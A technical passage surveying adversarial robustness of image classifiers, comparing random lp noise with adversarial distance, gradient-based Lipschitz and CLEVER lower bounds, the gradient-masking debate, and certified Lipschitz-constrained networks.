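In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues extended the relation to noise drawn uniformly from an lp ball. At p = 1, most entries of the noise are small and a few are large, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise. At p = ∞, the entries are independent and uniformly distributed, which resembles the error from rounding pixel values.

Let v be a random vector from the lp ball of radius 1, and let τ be a failure rate, such as 1.5%. The noise radius is

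n_p(x) = the smallest α for which the class at x + αv differs from the class at x with probability at least τ.

The lp norm of random noise that changes the classifier's label is an upper bound on the adversarial distance r_p(x), but it is too large by a factor of tens or hundreds. Dividing it by the theoretical ratio between the two gives a better estimate of r_p(x), though this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

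For a linear classifier with weights w, Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper gives

ζ_1 · F ≤ n_p(x) / r_p(x) ≤ ζ_2 · F, where F = d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖_2.

The numbers ζ_1 and ζ_2 depend on the failure rate but not on the image, the weights or d. The theorem holds for every p from 1 to ∞ if the failure rate is below a fixed limit.

The factor F is the largest change in the score that a perturbation of length 1 can cause, divided by the typical change caused by random noise from the same ball. The largest change is ‖w‖_q, by Hölder's inequality. Random noise v changes the score by w·v, whose standard deviation is of the order of ‖w‖_2 / d^(1/p). The proof bounds the probability that |w·v| is large enough to cancel the margin. Markov's inequality, applied to the square of w·v, shows that small noise rarely cancels the margin. The Paley-Zygmund inequality, which also uses the fourth power, shows that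 larger noise does so often enough.

At p = 2, q is also 2, so the two norms of w cancel and F = √d for every linear classifier. The direction of w doesn't affect F because l2 length doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In every other norm, F depends on how w is spread over the pixels. The table gives F for three kinds of weights on CIFAR-10 images.

| p | One nonzero weight | Random weights | Weights of equal size |
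|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 222 | 55 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| ∞ | 1 | 44 | 55 |

F always lies between √d and d^(1/p). A classifier that uses a single pixel tolerates almost no more random l∞ noise than adversarial l∞ perturbation, because the noise changes that pixel by nearly as much as an attacker would. The same classifier tolerates much more random l1 noise than adversarial l1 perturbation, because an attacker would put the whole perturbation on that pixel, while random noise spreads it over all 3,072.

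The middle column uses a limit that Franceschi and colleagues derive for weights that point in a random direction. As d grows, F/√d approaches

√2 · (Γ((2p − 1) / (2(p − 1))) / √π)^(1 − 1/p) for p > 1,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This limit is 1.17 at p = 1.5, 1 at p = 2 and 0.80 at p = ∞. The √d relation thus holds for typical weights whenever p is above 1. At p = 1, F depends on the largest single weight, which keeps growing relative to the others as their number rises. F then approaches √(2d ln d), so an extra factor of √(2 ln d) appears. For CIFAR-10 images this factor is about 4.

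### From linear classifiers to deep networks

For deep networks, the 2018 paper replaces the curvature condition with the requirement that the boundary be "locally approximately flat". The definition uses two planes parallel to the boundary at the boundary point closest to the image. One plane is nearer to the image than that point by a fraction γ of the distance between the point and the image, and the other is further away by the same fraction. Within an lp ball of radius η around the image, every point on the near side of the first plane must have the image's class, and every point beyond the second must have another class. The boundary may bend or have kinks between the planes, so the condition suits ReLU networks, whose boundaries have many kinks.

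Under this condition, Theorem 1 still holds with the gradient at the closest boundary point in place of w, the lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ, and the upper bound multiplied by 1 + γ. The radius η must be at least the upper bound on the noise radius, so the boundary has to stay between the planes out to hundreds of times the adversarial distance. Deep networks are unlikely to satisfy this everywhere, but Franceschi and colleagues note that the condition only needs to hold with high probability. They also show slices through an ImageNet network's boundary that look nearly straight along random directions.

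### Tests on MNIST and ImageNet

The 2018 paper combines the theorem and the random-weight limit into one estimate:

n_p(x) ≈ ζ_0 √d · (Γ((2p − 1) / (2(p − 1))) / √π)^(1 − 1/p) · r_p(x).

The constant ζ_0 absorbs the √2 from the limit. The first test used a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 on MNIST with 84% accuracy. A search over radii gave the noise radius in each norm for 1,000 test images at a failure rate of 1.5%. With the best fit, ζ_0 ≈ 0.72, the estimate closely matched the measurements for all tested values of p.

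The second test used VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images and kept the constant fitted on MNIST, so it tested a prediction without refitting. The predictions again closely matched the measurements across the tested norms.

For d = 150,528, the estimate is that random noise has to be about 198 times the adversarial distance in l2 (0.72 × 0.707 × 388) and about 158 times in l∞ (0.72 × 0.564 × 388) to change the class 1.5% of the time.

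A flat boundary also allows a direct calculation, which shows how much the single constant leaves out. When no small group of weights dominates, w·v is nearly normal with standard deviation s · ‖w‖_2 / d^(1/p). The factor s depends only on p and is 1.41 at p = 1, 1 at p = 2 and 0.58 at p = ∞. The ratio n_p(x) / r_p(x) is then F / (2.17s). The table compares the estimate with this calculation for weights in a random direction.

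| p | Estimate with ζ_0 = 0.72 | Flat boundary, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 231 | 186 |
| 2 | 198 | 179 |
| 4 | 172 | 189 |
| ∞ | 158 | 247 |

In l2, the direct result doesn't depend on the weights, so the estimate is about 10% too high for any flat boundary. In l∞, the estimate would be correct if ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2 were 0.51√d, compared with 0.80√d for random weights. The weights of trained classifiers are probably less evenly spread than random ones, since some pixels matter more than others. The good fit at p = ∞ may therefore come from two errors that cancel, and the constant may not hold for a network with a different pattern of gradients.

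The adversarial distance in the VGG-19 test is also uncertain, because it came from DeepFool. If DeepFool overstated it by a factor of about 3.4, as it did for the undefended ResNet-50, the true l2 ratio would be nearer 700 than 198. The boundary would then come close to the image only in a narrow region that random noise mostly misses, and a flat surface would approximate it poorly.

Both sets of experiments used undefended networks. Adversarially trained networks would probably be a hard test of the formula. SuperDeepFool's median distance for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 0.80. With a flat boundary, a 1.5% failure rate would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.80 / 2.17 = 0.37 in every entry. Such noise would push many pixels out of range, and clipping them would change the noise's distribution. For the undefended ResNet-50, whose median distance was 0.09, the standard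 deviation would be only 0.04, which is usually small enough to keep pixels in range.

### Rounding and other kinds of noise

Storing an image with fewer brightness levels, or quantising it, rounds every entry to the nearest level. If the levels are Δ apart, the errors are roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, which is noise from an l∞ ball of radius Δ/2. The estimate at p = ∞ then gives the coarsest step that leaves the class unchanged with probability 98.5%:

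Δ = (2ζ_0 / √π) · √d · r_∞(x).

For a 224 by 224 image, Δ is 315 times the l∞ distance. Storing each entry in 3 bits leaves 8 levels, about 32 brightness steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. The formula predicts that this rounding will usually leave the class unchanged if the l∞ distance is at least 0.10 of a brightness step. The network could therefore tolerate visible rounding even if an attacker could change the class with a perturbation too small for an 8-bit image to store.

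Franceschi and colleagues checked the prediction on 8,000 ImageNet images with VGG-19. The prediction was a good approximation of the number of bits each image needed, and most images kept their class at about 3 bits. The test didn't match the model exactly, because the quantiser adapted its levels to each image and added dithering, which scatters the rounding errors to make them less visible.

The analysis also covers Gaussian noise whose strength varies between pixels or is correlated across them. If Σ is the covariance matrix, scaled so that the variances sum to 1, the factor is ‖w‖_2 / ‖√Σ w‖_2. It equals √d when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong at every pixel, and falls when the noise is concentrated on pixels with large weights. The constants for Gaussian noise are explicit. At a failure rate of 1.5%, the ratio for a linear classifier lies between 0.35 and 1.13 times the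 factor, and direct calculation gives 0.46 times the factor.

One test of the theory added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet images. At a failure rate of 15%, the theory predicted ratios between √d/2 and 2√d for VGG-19. Most results fell in or near this range, but the ratio could exceed it for images with many white pixels. White pixels are often part of the background, so the network probably gives them less weight than they would have in a random direction.

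### Vulnerability and image size

The factor √d also appears in work on why networks are vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the change an attack causes in the training loss. To first order, an lp perturbation of size ε raises the loss by at most ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

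To compare image sizes fairly, the change per pixel must stay constant, so the budget in lp must grow as d^(1/p). If the entries of g have typical size a, then ‖g‖_q grows as d^(1/q) · a. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the damage, which is the product of the budget and ‖g‖_q, grows as d · a in every norm. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth proportional to d, which would be correct if a stayed constant. But standard methods give each initial weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. This makes a shrink as 1/√d, so the damage grows as √d.

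At initialisation, the l2 norm of a score's gradient doesn't depend on d, while its l1 norm grows as √d. For a given margin, the l∞ adversarial distance therefore shrinks as 1/√d. The noise radius in l∞ is about √d times that distance, so it doesn't change with d. So larger images make a network easier to attack at a fixed change per pixel, but not less tolerant of random noise.

The theorems cover feedforward networks of ReLU units at initialisation. They assume that

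- each ReLU passes on half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice;
- every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.

For norms other than l2, the paths from each pixel to the output must also have the same structure, which is nearly true of convolutional networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that training breaks the assumptions about weights and that the theorems don't cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers. Averaging neighbouring values within the network also reduces the gradients.

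They therefore tested trained networks, enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels and training similar networks at each size. The l1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, although accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training reduced this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but at that strength accuracy had begun to fall.

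Copying pixels adds no information, so the growth in vulnerability on these images is avoidable and comes from how the network learns. A classifier that first averaged each block of copies back to one pixel would have the same l∞ distance at every size, because dividing a weight equally among the copies leaves ‖w‖_1 unchanged.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that the √d prediction still held after training because batch normalisation kept the networks close to their initial state. Batch normalisation rescales the signals in each layer using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Replacing it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the relation between vulnerability and input dimension. The theorems therefore describe networks correctly at initialisation, but whether the prediction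 holds after training depends on the training method.

The question remains open for real high-resolution images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large photographs to a series of lower resolutions and attacked both standard and robustness-enhanced networks in l2. Attacks consistently became easier as resolution rose. Some theories attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional space, but they assume each class spreads smoothly over that space. The measurements contradict this assumption because the region each class occupies shrank exponentially with dimension. The paper doesn't establish whether the data or the networks cause the effect.

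Results from Galloway and colleagues also give a reason not to rank networks by their tolerance to noise. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, batch normalisation raised top-5 accuracy under Gaussian noise from 64.9% to 68.8% but lowered it under an l∞ attack from 34.2% to 24.5%. Theorem 1 allows this even for a flat boundary. Gaussian noise behaves like l2 noise, so tolerance to it depends on ‖w‖_2, whereas the l∞ distance depends on ‖w‖_1. If a network's gradients spread more evenly over the pixels, its tolerance to Gaussian noise can therefore rise while its l∞ distance falls. Strong noise can also carry images beyond the region where the boundary is nearly flat.

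### Training and testing with random lp noise

Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) used random lp noise as a test in its own right in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. One of their measures averages the error over nine values of p from 0 to ∞, with ten noise sizes for each. For p = 0, the noise sets a share of the entries to 0 or 1. Another measure is the relative increase in error under six kinds of noise that people can barely see.

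On CIFAR-10, the faint noise raised the error of one ordinarily trained network from 5.4% to about 6.3%, a relative increase of 17%. The six kinds of noise included l2 noise of length 0.5, the usual limit on adversarial perturbations. If the boundary is flat, noise of that length changes an image's class more than 1.5% of the time only when the image is within 0.02 of the boundary. Few images are that close, so the absolute increase is small.

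Training on noise from one norm also protected networks against noise from the others, except at p = 0. Training with p = 0.5 or p = 1 protected better against l∞ noise than l∞ training did. Siedel and colleagues had expected the protection to be more specific to each norm because the lp balls differ so much in volume. Their explanation is that random samples from balls with similar p mostly fall in the same region.

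In the linear theory, noise affects a flat boundary through the standard deviation of w·v, which depends on the standard deviation of each entry and on ‖w‖_2. The value of p therefore hardly matters once the noise has the same strength per pixel. For example, the faint noise for CIFAR-10 has a radius of 25 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.01 in l∞, which gives standard deviations of about 0.012, 0.009 and 0.006. The radii look very different, but the three tests are nearly the same. This does not hold for adversarial perturbations, because an attacker adapts the shape of the perturbation to the norm.

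Mixing several kinds of noise worked best. A mixture of p = 0, 2 and ∞ reduced the average error on a standard set of 19 corruptions, including blur and weather effects, by 13 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets. The best single norm in that comparison, p = 0.5, reduced it by 6 points. The mixture raised the error on clean images by 1.8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the mixture reduced the corruption error by only 2.8 points. Adding six more values of p brought no consistent gain, as one would expect if most of them are redundant.

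Siedel and colleagues didn't test their networks against attacks. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that training with noise improved adversarial robustness on high-dimensional data marginally at most and significantly reduced accuracy. The √d relation explains this, since on CIFAR-10, l2 noise of length 2.5 crosses a flat boundary 0.10 away from the image only 1.5% of the time. To ensure a distance of 0.5 at the same failure rate, the noise would need a length of 12.8, or a standard deviation of 0.23 in every entry, which would obscure much of the image.

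## Lower bounds from gradients: the Lipschitz bound and the CLEVER score

Attacks give upper bounds on the robust distance, and random-noise tests give only estimates. A lower bound requires a limit on how quickly the logit margin can fall as the image changes. For a linear classifier, that limit is ‖w‖_q everywhere. A deep network's gradient varies from point to point, so the limit has to hold at every point a perturbation might pass through.

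### The local Lipschitz bound

A function g has Lipschitz constant L in the lp norm if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖_p for all inputs x and y. If g is differentiable, the smallest such L is the largest value of ‖∇g‖_q, where q is the dual exponent of p.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this into a lower bound on the robust distance for any p. Let g_j be the logit margin of the predicted class over a rival j, and suppose that a perturbation δ of length at most R changes the class to j. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the margin falls from g_j(x) to zero or below. By Hölder's inequality, its rate of fall is never more than ‖∇g_j‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The whole line lies inside the lp ball of radius R around x, so

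g_j(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p · (the largest ‖∇g_j(y)‖_q over all y in the ball).

Dividing by the largest gradient norm gives a lower bound on ‖δ‖_p. The argument covers only perturbations up to R, so the bound can't exceed R. Taking the worst rival gives

r_p(x) ≥ min{ R, min over j of g_j(x) / max ‖∇g_j(y)‖_q }.

Every R gives a valid bound, so an evaluator can choose the R that gives the largest one. A larger R allows a larger bound, but it also includes more points where the gradient may be steep. For a linear classifier, the bound equals the exact distance.

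In the formula, moving from l2 to another norm changes the shape of the ball, so the maximum covers different images, and changes the norm used to measure the gradient. In l∞, for example, the ball's corners are at an l2 distance of R√d from its center, and the gradient's l1 norm can be √d times its l2 norm.

The two-pixel classifier on which DeepFool overshot, f(a, b) = 1 − a − b² with the image (0, 0.5), shows both effects. The margin at the image is 0.75, and the gradient is (−1, −2b). Within the ball of radius R around the image, the gradient is steepest where b = 0.5 + R.

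| Norm | Largest gradient norm in the ball | Local bound | Bound using all valid images | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 + 2R | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| l2 | √(1 + (1 + 2R)²) | 0.373 | 0.335 | 0.442 |
| l∞ | 2 + 2R | 0.291 | 0.25 | 0.323 |

The fourth column uses the whole pixel range instead of the ball, which gives a weaker bound in every norm. Hein and Andriushchenko expect this difference to be large for good classifiers. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep only between classes, and a global constant reflects only the steep parts.

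### Why the largest gradient is hard to find

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, quickly gives the gradient at one point, but finding the gradient's largest norm over a ball in 3,072 dimensions is a non-convex problem with no efficient general solution. An incomplete search underestimates this maximum, which makes the bound too large and overstates robustness, as a weak attack does.

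Hein and Andriushchenko avoided the search by deriving formulas that never underestimate the maximum, but only for l2 and only for Gaussian kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. Their local estimates of the maximum were up to 8 times smaller than global ones, so the certificates were up to 8 times larger. With more layers, the formula has to include almost every path through the network, and the amount of computation rises rapidly.

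Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers takes less computation. For a linear layer, the constant is the operator norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. The product is always a valid global constant, but it assumes that one perturbation can cause the worst case in every layer at once.

A small network can compute the larger of two non-negative pixels as max(a − b, 0) + b. Its first layer computes a − b and b and applies a ReLU to each, and its second layer adds the results. If neither pixel changes by more than t, their maximum can't change by more than t either, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1 in l∞. It is also 1 in l1 and l2.

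| Norm | Operator norm of a layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Largest column sum of absolute weights | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| l2 | Largest singular value | 1.62 | 1.41 | 2.29 |
| l∞ | Largest row sum of absolute weights | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In l∞, the first layer's worst case raises a and lowers b, while the second layer's worst case occurs when both of its inputs rise. The two can't happen together, so the product is four times too large and the certificate four times too small. A similar factor for every few layers would make a deep network's certificate useless.

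### CLEVER: estimating the maximum from samples

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, first extended the local bound to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at some points. They then proposed to estimate the largest gradient statistically. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), works for any p:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the lp ball of radius R around the image, and compute ‖∇g_j‖_q at each.
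2. Keep the largest of these values.
3. Repeat until there are 500 batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper endpoint, â.
5. Return the smaller of R and g_j(x) / â.

Repeating this for every rival class and taking the minimum gives an untargeted score. The choice of distribution comes from a theorem in extreme-value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, which the distribution of a bounded gradient norm must also have.

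The full procedure needs 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. This takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3 on the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave scores similar to those from the full procedure.

They compared the scores with the distances found by two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's (CW) and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. The table gives some of the averages, using the attack with the shorter average distance in each norm.

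| Network and target class | l2 attack | l2 CLEVER | l∞ attack | l∞ CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, any | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, any | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, random | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, random | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10, runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
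| Bounded ReLU, MNIST, least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 | 0.276 | 0.257 |

In the first four rows, the attack distance is 1.3 to 2.7 times the score in l2, but 5 to 9 times the score in l∞. Weng and colleagues suggest that a wide gap may mean a better attack exists but is still undiscovered. That is plausible here, because the l∞ attack used only eight budgets, the smallest being 0.01. The gap could also be wide because the score is too low.

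The sampling radius is another reason for caution. Weng and colleagues give R = 5 for all experiments. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so nearly every l2 sample is about 5 away from the image, whereas the CW attack on the CIFAR-10 networks needed average distances of only 0.16 to 0.29. In l∞, a radius of 5 lets each entry move by five times the pixel range. The score therefore depends on gradients much farther from the image than the adversarial examples are, and these may be larger or smaller than the gradients nearby.

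CLEVER estimates a lower bound but does not certify one. A true lower bound cannot exceed the length of a successful attack, but the average CLEVER score exceeded the average attack length in both norms in the fifth row and in l2 in the sixth. On Inception-v3, the l2 score exceeded the CW distance for 15 to 25% of images, depending on the target. This happened for at most 4% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and never in l∞ on the ImageNet networks.

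The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the batch maxima acceptably for at least 93% of images on every network. A good fit to the observed values doesn't rule out a steep region that the samples missed. If such a region fills one billionth of the ball, all 512,000 samples will miss it 99.95% of the time.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He argued that CLEVER, like attacks, fails under gradient masking, in which a network gives no useful gradients although adversarial examples exist. Gradient masking was common at the time, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found it in seven defences from a single conference.

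His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round every input entry up to one of 255 levels. The images hardly change, so the network remains vulnerable. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER scores the network as very robust.

A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which have a finite constant, and made them so narrow that samples almost never land on one. For images, the ramps must be extremely narrow, because a single pixel value on a ramp can produce a nonzero gradient. CLEVER's samples for one CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, so the ramps would have to cover well under a billionth of each step.

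He also pointed out that computers round numbers, so saturated units can produce gradients of exactly zero even without a deliberate defence. The CLEVER score does not indicate when this happens.

The reply by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *On Extensions of CLEVER*, describes the score as a tool for designers who know how their network processes an image. CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation from the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final probability step. If the network includes a known staircase function, the evaluator can keep it when computing the output but treat it as the identity when computing the gradient.

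Two transformations that mask gradients did not inflate the CLEVER score in a test on 100 images with a DenseNet for ImageNet. Cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average l2 score by 22 to 28%, and JPEG compression lowered it by 19 to 22%.

The reply shows how to handle masking that the evaluator recognises, which Goodfellow had already conceded might be possible. It doesn't help with masking that nobody notices, and it doesn't make CLEVER a lower bound, since the substituted gradient isn't the gradient of the actual network.

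The bounded ReLU network from the first CLEVER paper may be an example. Its units have constant output above a cap, so their gradients are zero there. For the least likely class on MNIST, this defence raised the l2 CLEVER score from 1.257 to 3.312, while the attack distance barely changed, from 2.377 to 2.349. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as evidence that the defence worked.

The reply also gives a bound for smooth networks that uses second derivatives. If b is ‖∇g(x)‖_q at the image and a is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, a perturbation of length t reduces the margin by at most bt + at²/2. The distance is then at least (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a. On the two-pixel example, this bound is 0.5 in l1, 0.411 in l2 and 0.323 in l∞, and it is exact in l1 and l∞. For deep networks, Weng and colleagues estimated a by sampling, and only for l2. The resulting score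 was slightly higher on average than the first-order score when the target was the runner-up class, but lower for random and least likely target classes.

### Networks with a known constant in l2

Instead of estimating the constant of a finished network, a designer can fix it in advance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks in which every layer has constant 1, so the product is also 1. Certifying an image then takes one pass through the network. If L is the constant for the whole vector of scores, with input and output both measured in lp, the certificate is

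(logit margin over the highest rival) / (2^(1/q) · L).

The divisor is L for p = 1, √2 · L for p = 2 and 2L for p = ∞.

In l2, orthogonal matrices are the natural building block because they preserve a vector's length, so the product of their norms isn't pessimistic. Designers can add a training penalty that makes the weights approximately orthogonal. To make them exactly orthogonal, they can compute each weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or update the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices. Training also has to enlarge the margins, because a network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii even if its Lipschitz constant is small.

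*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the last approach to two billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at three l2 radii, in per cent. BRONet is a strong competitor from 2025. "Extra data" means additional training images from a generative model.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
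| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, extra data | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, extra data | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The largest radius is 0.42, still below the usual l2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, and a version trained for larger perturbations certified 22.4% at a radius of 1. BRONet with extra data had reached 40.7% at 36/255 with 86 million parameters, so the much larger LipNeXt gained only half a percentage point at that radius.

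Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A transformer's attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the gradient grows without limit as the input grows.

### Why l∞ needs different layers

An orthogonal matrix can change a vector's l∞ length. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (1, 1), whose l∞ length is 1, into (1.41, 0). For a vector with d entries, the length can grow by a factor of up to √d. If a second layer undoes the rotation, the two layers together leave the input unchanged, but the product of their l∞ norms can be as large as d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The only orthogonal matrices with l∞ norm 1 are those that reorder the entries and flip some signs.

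Another way for ordinary layers to satisfy an l∞ limit is to bound the l∞ norm of every weight matrix, the standard construction described in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). With a bound of 1, the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 1, so the unit computes at most a weighted average of its inputs, with some signs flipped. Averaging shrinks most differences between images, which also shrinks the logit margin.

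*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum in each unit with the l∞ distance between the unit's input z and a stored vector w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, the unit's output changes by no more than the l∞ norm of the change in z. Every unit in a layer may change by that amount, but the l∞ norm of the layer's change is only the largest of these changes, so the layer still has Lipschitz constant 1.

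The same design fails with l2 distances. If m units in a layer each change by t, the layer's output changes by t√m in l2 distance, so the Lipschitz constant can grow at every layer.

In an l∞-distance network, a perturbation of l∞ size ε can lower the winning score by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the margin. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) cites a proof that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any function with l∞ Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded domain. These networks are probably harder to train than ordinary ones. A unit's output depends only on the entry where its input and weights differ most, so each image adjusts only one weight per unit.

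The alternative is to certify in l2 and convert the radius to l∞. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art l∞ results come from converting l2 certificates based on random noise. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, dividing the l2 radius by √3,072 gives a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an l∞ radius of 0.65/255 (from 36/255 in l2) and 55.8% at 1.9/255 (from 108/255). Certifying the usual l∞ budget of 8/255 this way would need an l2 radius about four times the largest in the table.

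The conversion loses less if the first layer gives many pixels zero weight. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) measures the first layer's input in l∞ and everything after it in l2. The first layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most √d times its largest singular value, and also at most the sum of the l2 lengths of its columns. A pixel with zero weight has a column of zeros, which adds nothing to this sum. If only k of the image's d entries have nonzero weights, the factor √d falls to √k.

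## Guarantees for every p from l1 and l∞ alone

The certificates described so far need a separate calculation for each p, and converting one from l2 to l∞ can shrink its radius by a factor of √d. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, asked whether two certificates, one in l1 and one in l∞, could cover every norm between them. Suppose we prove that the predicted class is constant throughout the l1 ball of radius ε_1 and the l∞ ball of radius ε_∞ around an image. How large an lp ball do these two proofs cover?

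Croce and Hein assume that ε_∞ < ε_1 < d · ε_∞, so that neither ball contains the other. If one did, the smaller ball would add nothing to the guarantee.

### Three bounds from the same two balls

Any perturbation that changes the class must lie outside both balls, so its l1 length is at least ε_1 and its l∞ length is at least ε_∞. A vector's lp length is never below its l∞ length, nor below its l1 length divided by d^(1−1/p). Norm inequalities alone therefore give

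r_p(x) ≥ max{ ε_∞, ε_1 / d^(1−1/p) }.

This bound is too pessimistic because it uses the two facts one at a time. The first is tight only for a single nonzero entry and the second only for entries of equal size, so no vector attains both. Proposition 3.1 of the paper finds the shortest vector that is outside both balls. It has one entry of size ε_∞ and spreads the remaining l1 length evenly over the other d − 1 entries, which gives

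r_p(x) ≥ (ε_∞^p + (ε_1 − ε_∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

This is the exact radius of the largest lp ball inside the union of the two balls. Nobody can improve it without knowing more about the classifier, because the class might change at exactly that vector.

The bound grows if the class is also constant on the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. Let k be the whole-number part of ε_1/ε_∞ and α the fraction left over. By Theorem 3.1, the largest lp ball inside the hull has radius

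ε_1 / (k + α^q)^(1/q), for p between 1 and ∞.

When ε_1/ε_∞ is a whole number, this equals ε_1^(1/p) · ε_∞^(1/q), which for p = 2 is the geometric mean √(ε_1 ε_∞).

An image with two pixels shows the difference between the union and the hull. With ε_∞ = 1 and ε_1 = 1.5, the l∞ ball is a square, and the corners of the l1 diamond stick out through its sides. The union has a notch at (1, 0.5), between a corner of the diamond and a corner of the square, which limits the l2 radius to 1.118. The hull closes every notch with a straight edge, which raises the radius to 1.342.

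The gain is much larger in higher dimensions. For an MNIST image (d = 784) with ε_1 = 1 and ε_∞ = 0.1, the l2 radius is max(0.1, 1/28) = 0.100 from norm inequalities, √(0.01 + 0.81/783) = 0.105 from the union and 1/√10 = 0.316 from the hull. The table covers other dimensions and norms, and its last row uses the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

| p | d | ε_1 | ε_∞ | Norm inequalities | Union | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
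| 2 | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 784 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 150,528 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| 1.5 | 784 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 784 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 12 | 8/255 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.614 |

Only the hull radius is independent of the dimension d. The union radius keeps falling towards ε_∞ as d grows. In this example, the radius from norm inequalities also falls until d = 100 and then stays at 0.1, which the l∞ certificate gives on its own.

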